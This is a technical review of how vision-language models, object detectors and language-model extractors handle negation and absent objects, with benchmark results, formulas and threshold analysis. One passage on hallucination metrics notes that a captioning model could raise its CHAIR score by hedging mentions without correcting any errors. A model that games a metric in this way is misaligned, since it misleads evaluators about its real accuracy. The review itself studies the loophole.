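NegCLIP has by far the highest recall. It is better than plain CLIP at finding the requested scene, such as a kitchen, but hardly any better at avoiding the denied object, such as a toaster. Among the retrieved photographs that fit the scene, the denied object is missing from 86% of NegCLIP's, 85% of plain CLIP's, and 88% of those from the model that Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned.

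ConCLIP fails more seriously, although its developers trained it specifically on negation, using captions built from templates. Sammani and colleagues found that it can return completely unrelated images for negated queries. Alhamoud and colleagues had already observed a likely cause. ConCLIP places all negated captions near the same point, whatever they negate, so "no cat" and "no car" become almost the same query. On 900 short queries, the first photograph ConCLIP returned matched the whole query only 30.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for CLIP without this training. The problem was not visible in ConCLIP's recall on NegBench, which was slightly higher than CLIP's.

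This failure is specific to one training method. On the same short queries, the model from Alhamoud and colleagues reached 53.1%, close to the 54.3% that Sammani and colleagues achieved by shifting CLIP's text representation without fine-tuning.

### Detectors that ignore "without"

Detectors also have trouble with negation and may draw the same box for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". Leong and colleagues avoid this by sending the detector only nouns. *What "Not" to Detect* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) instead trains detectors to handle the whole phrase.

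They gave GPT-4o photographs in which a red box marked one person or object, and it listed attributes that were present and others that were plausible but absent. It then wrote a true caption, such as "A woman without a red hoodie", and a false one, such as "A man without a hat" for a man wearing one. The photographs were also checked for other people whom the captions might fit. This process produced 91,110 captions, an estimated 2.3% of which contained errors.

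They also changed how the detector processes text. Normally "not" and "lying" have separate vectors, and the detector gives "not" little weight. Kang and colleagues merge the two into one vector in which "not" counts double:

$$h_{\text{not lying}}=\frac{2\,h_{\text{not}}+h_{\text{lying}}}{3}$$

With both changes, Grounding DINO's false positive rate on a set of negated descriptions fell from 63.2% to 44.1%. Its average precision, on a version of the measure that penalises drawing the same box for contradictory phrases, rose from 36.8 to 47.6. The trained detector can also find a "banana that is not unpeeled", which two lists of nouns can't represent. But its false positive rate is still too high to rely on.

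On the COCO questions from NegBench, Kang and colleagues gave the detector whole captions and chose the one with the highest score. Training raised its accuracy from 21.7% to 32.6%. Leong and colleagues' check, which also uses Grounding DINO but gives it only nouns, reached 75.8%. The two set-ups must differ somewhat, since Kang and colleagues report 16% for CLIP instead of the usual 39%. But the gap is large enough that removing the negation before the detector runs is clearly the better method for captions that only list objects.

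### One question about the whole text

Asking a multimodal model directly needs no training at all. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced VQAScore, which puts the whole text into one question:

> Does this figure show "{text}"? Please answer yes or no.

The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". There is no extraction, detector or rule for combining results.

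They compared it with methods that split a text into questions, using the same vision-language model for both. One test was Winoground, in which each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A method passes an item only if it picks the right image for each caption and the right caption for each image. Random guessing passes 16.7% of items, and people pass 85.5%.

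| Method | With InstructBLIP | With LLaVA-1.5 | With CLIP-FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 14.5% | 15.5% | 16.0% |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 14.0% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| VQAScore | 28.5% | 29.8% | 46.0% |

Splitting a caption into questions fails here because the questions don't preserve who is doing what. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", the Davidsonian method produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which doesn't identify which of the two people is meant. Ties probably explain the scores below chance, since two captions can easily have the same share of "yes" answers. VQAScore can still separate them if the model's probability of "Yes" is 0.7 for one and 0.6 for the other.

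Winoground is unusually hard for methods that split the text into parts. On a set of images generated from COCO captions, the Davidsonian method, which splits the text, scored 76.2 on a measure of how well scores separate good matches from bad ones, and VQAScore scored 79.4, both with LLaVA-1.5. On the Winoground items with negation, CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues trained for VQAScore, passed 60% and LLaVA-1.5 passed 40%, but such round figures suggest that there were very few of these items.

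### A yes-or-no question for each candidate

Finding an object takes more than one question, because the answer has to be a box, and GPT-4o found only 8.4% of the targets in RefCOCO's validation set when it wrote the box coordinates itself. In *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, Hu and Liu had a detector propose about five boxes per image and asked the model whether each one matched the description. If the model accepts exactly one box, that box is the answer. If it accepts several, it chooses among them, and if it accepts none, it chooses among all the proposed boxes.

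When asked about each box separately, GPT-4o found 71.7% of the targets and GPT-5 found 79.3%. GPT-4o found 62.1% when asked to choose among all the boxes at once. Much of the improvement therefore came from having boxes to choose from, and separate questions added almost ten percentage points. The detector needs only a general category such as "person", and the model receives the full description word for word.

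When GPT-4o rejects every box, the method still forces a choice. This suits RefCOCO, where the target is always present, but rejecting every box would be the natural way to answer "nothing there". GPT-4o rejected every box in 11% of cases, and the forced choice was right in 54.8% of those. Treating them as "nothing there" would therefore reduce the share of targets found by about six points, to 66%. Hu and Liu did not test images without a target or descriptions with negation, so the benefit of doing so is unknown.

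### Training a verifier on its own edits

A small model may be poor at such yes-or-no judgments. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, Huang, Du and Snoek (2026) trained one to do better without a stronger model or human labels. Their method, PROVE, is unrelated to the prompt-recovery method of the same name. Given a photograph and its true caption, the model changes one detail in the caption, for example from "red" to "blue". The same model then judges whether the changed caption fits the photograph and explains why. Finally, it uses that explanation to repair the caption and judges the result again.

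The training rewards edits that the judgment step misses or that the repair fails to correct, and it rewards repairs that pass the second judgment. Judging has no reward of its own and improves only because it shares weights with the other two jobs. The model could therefore reinforce its own misperceptions, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. An independent audit found that the accuracy of its judgments rose by 7.8 percentage points, which suggests that it mostly didn't.

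Qwen3.5-2B's average score across four benchmarks on objects, attributes and relations rose from 83.2 to 86.9. Training the same model on a larger model's judgments gave 86.3, so the method's main advantage is that it needs no larger model. Scores fell on some broader tests, including two of mathematical and academic reasoning. The edits change objects, attributes, numbers or relations but never add or remove a negation, so these results don't show that the trained model would handle negations such as "no toaster" any better.

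### How well models handle negation unaided

In 2025, even large open models had difficulty with negated questions. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn existing questions into negated ones, such as "Who did not write this book?", with two answers to choose from. The right answer to the original question becomes the wrong answer to the negated one. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best of the 20 open models tested, scored 92.2% on the original questions and 72.7% on the negated ones. It would have scored about 8% if it had ignored every "not", so it was handling most of the negations. People scored 89% on a sample, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

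In some model families, accuracy on negated questions first fell as models got larger and then rose again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that reads images better but still ignores "not" will choose the wrong answer more often.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, tested a related ability. Their "negative queries" contain no negation but ask about something that isn't in the image. For a photograph of a cat and a door frame, one question is "Can you see cat and pillar?" The model has to choose "No, but I can see cat and door frame" from five options. It must also answer the matching question about the cat and the door frame correctly to get credit for either. Guessing succeeds 4% of the time. These are the results on the COCO-based half of the benchmark:

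| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 28.9% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 74.5% | 68.1% | 47.0% | 21.8% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B, trained on similar questions | 80.0% | 78.9% | 71.2% | 30.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 77.8% | 78.1% | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.7% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 58.2% |

The "what" questions contain a false assumption, such as asking what the black cat is sitting on when the cat is white. Even Gemini-2.5-Flash often answered as if the assumption were true. Training on similar questions helped a lot with relations, which supports the case for training.

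Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports splitting the text instead. InternVL-3.5-14B correctly answered "no" about 80% of the time when asked about a single missing object, but only about 20% of the time when asked about a detailed description, with attributes and relations, that contained one error. Some of those errors concern relations, which are harder anyway, so length may not explain the whole drop. But a user who puts a long prompt into one VQAScore question risks the same failure.

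None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026. *NegVQA* covers only open models, and the strongest closed model in *FINER* is Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 2025. The eleven models Leong and colleagues tested have at most 13 billion parameters, yet the best answered 93% of the COCO negation questions correctly. Today's leading models probably handle "a kitchen with no toaster" at least as well, but it is less certain that they would notice one wrong relation in a long description.

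### What a direct answer leaves out

Defenders of explicit checks can accept all this and still object that a direct answer leaves no evidence to inspect. Suppose a model gives an image a VQAScore of 0.35 for "a kitchen with a sink and an oven but no toaster". The model may have detected a toaster or missed the oven, but a reader can't tell which from the score. An explicit check would show a box around the supposed toaster, and a person could see whether it was really a bread bin.

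Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't fill this gap. A person can compare the explanation with the photograph, but can't tell whether the answer depended on the explanation. Hu and Liu's method records which boxes the model accepted, but not why.

The evidence from an explicit check matters more when someone will look at it. Someone searching a large photo collection won't examine the boxes for every picture, and loses little by asking a strong model directly. A safety inspector who reports that a construction site has no barriers may have to justify that finding. But an explicit check also provides little evidence that something is absent, since it produces either a doubtful box with a low score or no box at all.

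## Whether the extraction is right

An explicit check looks only for what is on its list, so even a perfect detector can't correct a wrong list. Some lists fail because a program can't read them, which is easy to notice and fix, but a list that is readable and wrong is harder to catch.

### What the prompts ask for

In a prompt of only a few lines, Leong and colleagues instruct the model to list the present and absent nouns in each NegBench caption. The output must be in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with exactly two keys, `present` and `absent`. The next step looks up these keys by name, so if the model wrote `missing` instead of `absent`, the program would stop with an error or treat the caption as naming no absent objects. The prompt also forbids explanations, because a sentence before the list would make the output invalid JSON.

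The next two examples show absence, with the negation before the noun in "No book" and after it in "cake is not visible". Without the cake example, a weak model might look only for "no" before a noun and list the cake as present. The prompt has no example with "without" or "lacks", and none in which a word names an object without implying that it is present.

The prompt for finding a person from a short description is different and has a single key, `object_nouns`. The language model has to keep colours with their nouns, returning "orange shirt" instead of "shirt", because in a group photograph the detector would find a shirt on almost everyone.

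The model also has to leave out people and scenes. This makes sense because the check scores each person by how much of an object's box lies within that person's box. The detector's box for "man" would be the man's own box, so every man in the picture would get the full score for it. Its box for "park" would cover most of the photograph, so the person who took up the most space would score highest, whoever the description was about.

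These rules also remove useful information. One description in the collection is "a lady sitting next to a toddler wiping her mouth". The toddler would help identify the lady, but "toddler" is a person noun, so a model that follows the instructions has to drop it and can keep at most "mouth".

### Output that a program can read

Park and colleagues had a harder formatting problem because VIRO's language model writes a whole program. A validator checks the program for malformed lines, operators outside the permitted eleven and wrong arguments. When it finds a mistake, it returns a short error message and the language model tries again, for at most five rounds.

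The table shows how often VIRO and three other systems failed to produce a usable result on RefCOCO and two related collections. All four used the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B. One of the other three, HYDRA, has a language model plan step by step while it works on the image.

| System | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIRO | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.30% |
| ViperGPT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
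| NAVER | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| HYDRA | 28.5% | 36.0% | 32.4% |

Badly written code accounts for only part of the difference. The figures for HYDRA and NAVER also include cases where the system found no answer within its limit of seven attempts for HYDRA and five for NAVER.

A program that runs can still be wrong. For "an elephant to the left of a man", the language model might swap the two objects and write a program that looks for a man to the left of an elephant. VIRO's validator would accept it, because every operator and argument is legal. In the same way, this is valid JSON for "a kitchen with no toaster":

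```
{"present": ["kitchen", "toaster"], "absent": []}
```

When Park and colleagues left out the failed cases, VIRO found between 63% and 72% of the targets, depending on the dataset. On RefCOCOg, HYDRA found 67.1% and VIRO 66.6%, so HYDRA was about as accurate as VIRO when it produced an answer, although it may have failed on the harder descriptions. Some of the remaining errors come from the detector, and these figures don't separate them from errors caused by wrong programs.

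### Changing the model and changing the nouns

Leong and colleagues also ran two experiments on the content of the lists, and the results seem to conflict. One suggests that the choice of extractor hardly matters. Replacing Mistral with Qwen3 made little difference when the task was to find a person, as on the COCO questions. The check's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 80.0% on the short descriptions. On the long descriptions, results with the two models differed by about 0.6 points at the stricter requirements for box overlap.

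For the other experiment, they wrote down the nouns in 100 of the short descriptions and drew boxes around the related objects, all by hand. They tried two models for finding objects, Grounding DINO and the newer SAM 3. The last three columns show accuracy when the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes must be at least 50%, 75% or 90% of their combined area.

| Nouns from | Object boxes from | 50% | 75% | 90% |
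|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Grounding DINO | 82% | 74% | 59% |
| Mistral | SAM 3 | 74% | 68% | 54% |
| People | Grounding DINO | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| People | SAM 3 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| People | People | 98% | 98% | 98% |

At the 50% requirement, using nouns supplied by people added 11 points with Grounding DINO and 20 with SAM 3. Also using boxes supplied by people added another four or five points. Two errors remained: one came from heavily overlapping boxes, and the other was on a description that required reasoning.

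Both results can be true if Mistral and Qwen3 make the same mistakes. They may have learned similar patterns from similar text, or the prompt may specify the wrong thing. Any model that follows the prompt will drop the toddler, whereas a person who writes the list freely can keep her. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the two models' lists are alike, though, so they may instead make different mistakes equally often.

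However, better nouns probably account for only part of the 11-point gain. With Mistral's nouns, accuracy falls from 82% to 59% as the overlap requirement gets stricter, because many of the boxes around people are imprecise. With human nouns, it stays at 93%. The check finds people separately from the listed nouns, so better nouns shouldn't make those boxes tighter. Something else probably changed too, perhaps the boxes around people, and that could explain some of the gain.

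The experiment also doesn't test polarity. The prompt for these descriptions has no list of absent things, so Mistral never had to classify nouns as present or absent.

### Comparing parsers

Pokhrel and colleagues tested the extraction of negation directly. Two annotators marked the negated part and the denied object in 400 captions and expressions from six benchmarks. Each annotator labelled a different half, so it is unknown how often they would have agreed.

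NAES splits captions with a small text model called NegSplit, which has two versions, one trained from scratch and one that started from BERT-tiny, an existing language model. Pokhrel and colleagues compared both with four other parsers, including a lexical parser that relies on a fixed list of negation words and one built on spaCy, a software library for grammatical analysis. In the table, "Structure" means whether the caption is affirmative, hybrid or negation-only.

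| Parser | Structure right | Negated part exactly right | Denied object exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical parser | 91.0% | 30.8% | 37.8% |
| Hidden Markov model | 87.0% | 28.8% | 38.4% |
| spaCy | 83.8% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| DeBERTa with rules | 82.3% | 47.1% | – |
| NegSplit, from scratch | 95.3% | 72.4% | 45.6% |
| NegSplit, BERT-tiny | 96.3% | 70.9% | 45.9% |

For an explicit check, the denied object matters most, because the detector has to look for it. The best parser got it exactly right only 55% of the time. This overstates the problem, because a single extra word counts as an error, and a detector would probably still work if given "a toaster" instead of "toaster". With credit for partly correct answers, spaCy scored 76.5% and the two versions of NegSplit scored 71.5% and 73.3%.

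The multiple-choice captions were the easiest to parse. NegSplit, a 2-million-parameter model trained from scratch, identified the structure of 59 of the 60 COCO captions and all 40 VOC2007 captions. On VALSE, a collection of captions paired with false versions, it was right 88% of the time. Mistral is thousands of times larger, so it probably rarely misparses the COCO captions either. Extraction may therefore explain few of the errors that Leong and colleagues' check makes on those questions. This evidence is only indirect, though, because none of the six parsers is a large language model following a prompt.

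Better parsing barely changed retrieval. Pokhrel and colleagues ran 120 of the annotated queries with four parses: the annotators' own, the lexical parser's and one from each version of NegSplit. On the 60 COCO queries, the right photograph came first 30% of the time with all four parses. On the 60 video queries, the figure ranged from 31.7% to 35.0%, a difference of two queries, and the lexical parser did best.

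This doesn't mean that an explicit check can tolerate bad parsing, because the test didn't include a check for the negated objects. The system deleted the negated part of each query and ranked the images by what was left. A parser that deletes one word too many from "a kitchen with no toaster" will usually still leave "kitchen" to rank by.

Parsing may matter more when the system uses the negated part of the text. Pokhrel and colleagues tested such a system on NegRefCOCOg, a set of 440 negated expressions for which CLIP must choose between two regions of an image. For "silver refrigerator that is not open", their method scores each region against "silver refrigerator" and subtracts its score for "silver refrigerator that is open". CLIP alone reached 58.0% accuracy. The method reached 60.7% or 64.1% with NegSplit's parses, depending on the version, and 67.3% with rules written by hand for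 this collection. With so few expressions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Language models' own errors on negation

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) seems to give a stronger reason to distrust language models as extractors. Yoon, Lim and colleagues added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" They then looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form.

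On average across the benchmarks, the eight models repeated their answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of these cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was usually of the right kind, such as another city.

The models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal activity of four open models to find out why. Negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, negation fails to suppress it.

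These percentages are weak evidence of how often a language model would put "toaster" on the wrong list. To answer the question about Spain, the model has to produce a word that isn't in the question while a well-known answer competes with it. In extraction, "no" and "toaster" are both in the sentence, and the model only has to copy "toaster" to the right list. The negated questions are also odd, and a model might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the usual question.

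The study suggests testing sentences that deny something that is almost always there, such as "a kitchen with no sink". If strong expectations also interfere with extraction, errors should be more common in these sentences.

### Naming an object without claiming it is there

A caption can also mention an object without saying whether it is present. In "a bench for people to sit on", "people" explains what the bench is for, and there may be nobody in the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) call this a non-assertive mention in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*. Their benchmark, NAME-Bench, was released in October 2026 and contains 25,497 object mentions from captions that five vision-language models wrote for COCO photographs.

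Each mention gets two independent labels. The usage label is based only on the text and records whether the caption asserts that the object is there. The presence label is based only on the image and records whether the object is actually there. An asserted mention is concrete if the object is present and hallucinated if it is absent. A mention that the caption doesn't assert is non-assertive, whether or not the object is in the image.

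There are four kinds of non-assertive mention:

- Hedged: the caption is unsure, as in "possibly a remote control".
- Depictive: the object is only a picture, a logo or writing, as in "a painting of a ship".
- Purpose: the object is what something is for or what someone is waiting for, as with the people and the bench.
- Negation: the caption denies the object, as in "no cars are visible".

To build the benchmark, Hsu and colleagues searched the captions for words that name one of the 80 COCO categories. GPT-4o then classified each word from the caption alone, first by whether it referred to the object and then by whether the caption asserted that the object was present. It also had to quote the phrase it based each classification on. COCO's annotations determined whether the object was in the image. Hsu and colleagues removed ambiguous mentions and compounds such as "hot dog", and they dropped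 the category "orange" because GPT-4o often mistook the colour for the fruit.

Two people checked 250 of the mentions. They agreed with each other on 91.8% of the labels and with GPT-4o's usage labels about as often, at 90.9%. Where they agreed with GPT-4o on usage, they also agreed with its choice among the four kinds for 98.9% of the negations but only 82.6% of the hedges. The sample included at most 50 negations, but this is still better evidence about extraction than the question about Spain, because GPT-4o had to classify a word in the text it was given.

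### How two standard metrics count these mentions

Hsu and colleagues then tested two common ways of counting hallucinations. CHAIR is the word-matching count that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. THRONE instead uses language models to judge whether the caption implies that an object is in the picture. Hsu and colleagues put three questions to each of three small Flan-T5 models and took the majority of the nine votes. The table shows the share of mentions that each metric counted as hallucinations, as a range across the five captioning models.

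| Kind of mention | CHAIR | THRONE |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depictive | 36–52% | 58–66% |
| Purpose | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Negation | 30–68% | 0–14% |
| All non-assertive | 46–54% | 48–55% |

The rates are only about half partly because many of the mentioned objects are in the picture. CHAIR counts a mention as a hallucination only if the object appears in neither the annotations nor the human-written captions.

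THRONE handles negation much better than CHAIR but does no better overall. Replacing its small models with the larger Llama-3.1-8B reduced the share of non-assertive mentions that it counted as hallucinations, but this share was still 41% on the four newer captioning models, and 50% for hedges. This supports the idea that the prompt's wording can matter more than the choice of language model. THRONE's question is about what the caption implies, so even a good reader might answer "yes" for "possibly a bird".

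Non-assertive mentions are rare in ordinary captions from the four newer models (4.2% to 5.0% of object mentions), but so are hallucinations (5.7% to 8.9% of asserted objects). Hsu and colleagues estimate that non-assertive mentions make up 28% to 37% of the objects that CHAIR counts as hallucinated for these models, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5, an older model that hallucinates much more. A captioning model could therefore improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects with "possibly", without correcting any of its errors.

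An explicit check could make the same mistake. The two-key prompt has a key for negated objects, but none for objects that the sentence only mentions, such as the people who might sit on the bench. If the language model lists those people as present, the detector will find nobody and the check will reject a true caption. A third key would give the model a place to list them.

Another option is to remove such mentions before the check. Hsu and colleagues built a text-only filter that caught 62% to 69% of them. It also removed 2% to 4% of the real hallucinations in the newer models' captions, probably because those models use similar wording for things they are unsure of, whether or not they assert them. Hedges also have no single right treatment, since "possibly a bird" can count as a weak claim.

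### A sentence that two lists can't represent

Lists of "present" and "absent" objects can't represent a negated relation, however well the language model understands the sentence. In "a fruit not in a bowl", an example from Pokhrel and colleagues, "bowl" could go on either list or neither.

Suppose there are three photographs, each with an apple that scores 0.8 for "fruit". A bowl scores 0.8 when there is one in the photograph, and otherwise the best box for "bowl" scores 0.1. (The numbers are invented.) Leong and colleagues' rule then gives these results:

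| Photograph | The sentence is | "Bowl" absent | "Bowl" present | "Bowl" on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on a bare table | true | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Apple beside a bowl | true | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Apple in a bowl | false | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last two photographs always get the same score, although the sentence is true of only one of them, because they contain the same objects and the lists record nothing else. Neither a better language model nor a better detector can solve this.

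The check can also fail on "a skier not looking at the camera", another of the paper's examples. If the language model lists "camera" as an object that should be absent, the check will accept a skier staring into the lens, because the camera that took the photograph is almost never in it.

Such sentences are common in some collections. Of the 440 expressions in NegRefCOCOg, 246 deny that an object exists, while 163 deny an attribute, an event or a relation. The remaining 31 fit none of these categories.

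A richer format could store the relation together with its polarity:

```
{"present": ["fruit"], "denied_relations": [["fruit", "in", "bowl"]]}
```

The rule would then have to test whether the fruit is in the bowl, and the language model could make more kinds of mistakes, such as swapping the fruit and the bowl.

### A test that would settle the matter

The most direct way to measure extraction is to compare the extracted facts with a list made by people. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this for the related task of checking whether each step of a model's reasoning about a video or a route through a building matches what is visible. They use spaCy to extract objects, actions, times and spatial relations from each step's text.

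On 200 steps that people had annotated, 91% of the facts spaCy extracted were correct, and it found 84% of the facts it should have found. If the misses were independent, a list of three facts would be complete only about 59% of the time. Rahman and colleagues also found that an average of 14% of steps could not be verified, most often because the claim was abstract or something blocked the view.

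A similar test for explicit checks would need a few hundred sentences, including simple captions, non-assertive mentions and negated relations. One group of people would list every fact in each sentence, with its polarity, in any form they liked. A second group would follow the same prompt as the language models. The prompt or its format excludes any facts that appear only in the first group's lists. Differences between the models' lists and the second group's are the models' mistakes, and comparing the models would show whether they make the same ones.

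Researchers could then run the check on all these lists with the same detector and boxes around people, which would avoid the problem with the 100-sample experiment. If people who follow the prompt do no better than Mistral, the prompt needs rewriting. If they do much better, a stronger language model might be worth its cost.

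## What a detector can and cannot establish

Even with a correct list, an explicit check can reliably report "no toaster" only if its detector finds toasters when they are present. The detector may produce much the same output for a tiny, blurred or half-hidden toaster as for an empty worktop. Pokhrel and colleagues name small size, occlusion and failed recognition as causes of weak evidence, but they have not measured how often each occurs.

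### A dog that scores 0.45

Under Leong and colleagues' rule, a caption that denies an object scores higher than one that affirms it whenever the object's best box scores below 0.5. If a dog curled up under a table scores 0.45, the false caption that there is no dog scores 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, which is higher than the true caption's score.

The subtraction is sound. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so that 45% of the objects scoring 0.45 are present. With calibrated scores, "no dog" would be more likely than "dog", so it would be the right choice.

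Detector scores are often not calibrated. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAM 3* that average precision, the usual measure of a detector's quality, ignores calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. But at the same threshold, the check would then report many more objects as absent.

Detector scores can be far from probabilities. Using 900 scores from COCO images, Pokhrel and colleagues put the boundary between present and absent objects at 0.06 for the detector OWL-ViT. A dog that scores 0.30 is far above that boundary, yet the rule would still give "no dog" a score of 0.70. Leong and colleagues use Grounding DINO, whose scores are on a different scale, but Park and colleagues accept its boxes at scores of 0.2 or higher. If many objects that are present score between 0.2 and 0.5, this could explain some of the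 check's errors on the COCO questions.

### Fitting a boundary

The remedy is to learn from examples which scores go with present objects. A common choice is the logistic curve, which turns a score $s$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{present}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w(s-c)}}$$

Here $c$ is the score at which presence and absence are equally likely, and $w$ determines how quickly the probability changes near $c$. If $c$ were 0.30 and $w$ were 15, a score of 0.45 would mean a 90% chance of a dog, and the true caption would rank first by a wide margin.

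Fitting the curve requires scores for both present and absent objects. The reference values in NAES come from such a fit to CLIP's similarities, which Pokhrel and colleagues repeated with different amounts of data. The boundary was 0.234 with 20,000 web images, 0.217 with 150,000 and 0.215 with 300,000, so it changed little beyond 150,000. Other models need their own boundary, since it was 0.147 for a CLIP model trained on different data.

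With the largest sample, an object labelled present outscored one labelled absent in about 90% of random pairs. However, the labels came from a detector, OWL-ViT, so if OWL-ViT missed a toaster, the image counted as having none in both the fitting and this test.

The right boundary also depends on how common the object is. If the curve was fitted to equal numbers of present and absent objects, and a share $\pi$ of the new images contains the object, the boundary moves to

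$$c'=c+\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With the invented values above, it stays at 0.30 if half the photographs contain a dog but rises to about 0.50 if one in twenty does. In the second collection, a score of 0.45 means only a one-in-three chance of a dog. A low-scoring box labeled "toaster" should therefore be trusted more in a photograph of a kitchen than in one of a beach.

Even a fitted threshold leaves many errors. Pokhrel and colleagues used OWL-ViT to choose between a caption that affirms an object and one that denies it, and their method mostly checked whether the best score exceeded 0.06. Almost one answer in five was wrong, although some of those errors came from parsing the captions.

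Other methods need less data but provide less information. Park and colleagues set a separate threshold for each name, which limits how many other things the detector accepts as elephants but doesn't show how many elephants it rejects. Wang and Lai acknowledge a similar limitation in CLOSE, which lets the user control the share of refusals but not the share of errors. To find out how often a detector misses toasters, someone has to run it on pictures known to contain toasters.

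### Boxes around things that are not there

A detector can also give a high score to the wrong object. If a bread bin scores 0.7 for "toaster", the check will probably reject a true sentence saying that the kitchen has no toaster. According to *T-Rex-Omni* (2025), text-prompted detectors have trouble with categories that look alike and are hard to distinguish in words, such as dogs and muffins.

VIRO's extra tests are meant to catch such boxes. Park and colleagues added its parts one at a time and measured the results on the no-target cases and on RefCOCO's people:

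| Part added | No-target cases rejected | Targets found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 22.8% | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| Program of operators | 38.9% | 74.6% | 56.8% |
| Tests of spatial relations | 39.3% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| CLIP test, same threshold for every name | 43.1% | 74.4% | 58.8% |
| CLIP test, separate threshold for each name | 50.2% | 71.9% | 61.1% |

The program improves both results, and the CLIP test with a single threshold costs almost nothing. The separate thresholds reject another 7.1% of the no-target cases but lose 2.5% of the targets. If a share $p$ of the images has no target, they increase the number of right answers when

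$$0.071\,p>0.025\,(1-p)$$

This is true when $p$ is above about 26%. A robot searching a building for one cup would benefit, but someone captioning photographs of known people would not.

### Where to set the threshold

The detector's own threshold involves the same trade-off. When Park and colleagues raised Grounding DINO's threshold, VIRO rejected more no-target cases but found fewer targets. They chose a fairly low value, 0.2, so that the detector would miss few real objects, because VIRO's later steps can remove a false box but can't recover an object the detector missed.

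For a check on negation, the best threshold depends on which answer has to be reliable. Suppose a detector searches 100 kitchens with a toaster and 100 without, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Boxes in kitchens with a toaster | Boxes in kitchens without | "Toaster" is right | "No toaster" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90 | 30 | 75% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 5 | 92% | 70% |

The low threshold makes a finding of "no toaster" more reliable, and the high one makes a finding of "toaster" more reliable. A check could use both and mark scores between them as "unsure". Here, 55 kitchens would be marked unsure, 30 with a toaster and 25 without, and a person could look at those. Someone certifying that a construction site has no unguarded edges would want the low threshold, even though it produces more false alarms.

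### Predicting presence separately from location

Most detectors use the same candidate box to determine both what an object is and where it is. These tasks can conflict, because recognising a toaster may require looking at the whole kitchen, while placing a box around it requires attention to a small area.

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, separates the two. It adds a vector called a presence token, which is used only to predict whether the image contains the named thing anywhere. Each candidate then gets a score on the assumption that the thing is there, and SAM 3 multiplies the two:

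$$\text{score}=P(\text{phrase is in image})\times P(\text{candidate matches}\mid\text{phrase is in image})$$

If a bread bin scores 0.8 as a candidate toaster but the presence score is 0.1, multiplying the two gives a final score of only 0.08. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), which tests SAM 3 on remote-sensing images, explains that with presence scored separately, the candidate scores can serve mainly to distinguish objects from the background.

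Carion and colleagues tested presence on a collection that includes many phrases for absent things, some of them chosen to be confusing. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the numbers of correct and incorrect answers for present things ($TP$, $FN$) and absent things ($TN$, $FP$):

$$\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A score of 0.82 would mean the detector was right 91% of the time if half the phrases were present and both kinds of error were equally common.

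| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the presence token | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Training with up to 30 confusing absent phrases per image | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Replacing the full model's presence score with an AI verifier's | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The first two rows come from separate, shorter training runs, so only the changes within each row are comparable. The confusing phrases had a much larger effect than the token, and five per image raised the coefficient to 0.62. A detector therefore seems to need training on plausible objects that are absent from the image, much as CLIP needs captions that contain negation.

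People scored 0.94, so SAM 3 is still clearly less reliable than a person. The best automatic result came from asking the AI verifier, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether every instance of the phrase has been marked. This is close to what supporters of direct questions recommend.

SAM 3 is better suited than older detectors to a rule like $1-P$ because Carion and colleagues count only predictions that score above 0.5, so a model does well only if its scores work with that cut-off. On their measure, which combines presence and location, the small version of Grounding DINO scored 3.4 for boxes and SAM 3 scored 55.7. The gap was much smaller on COCO, where Grounding DINO had an average precision of 45.7 and SAM 3 had 56.4. The unusual phrases in the new collection account for some of the larger gap, but calibration probably contributes too.

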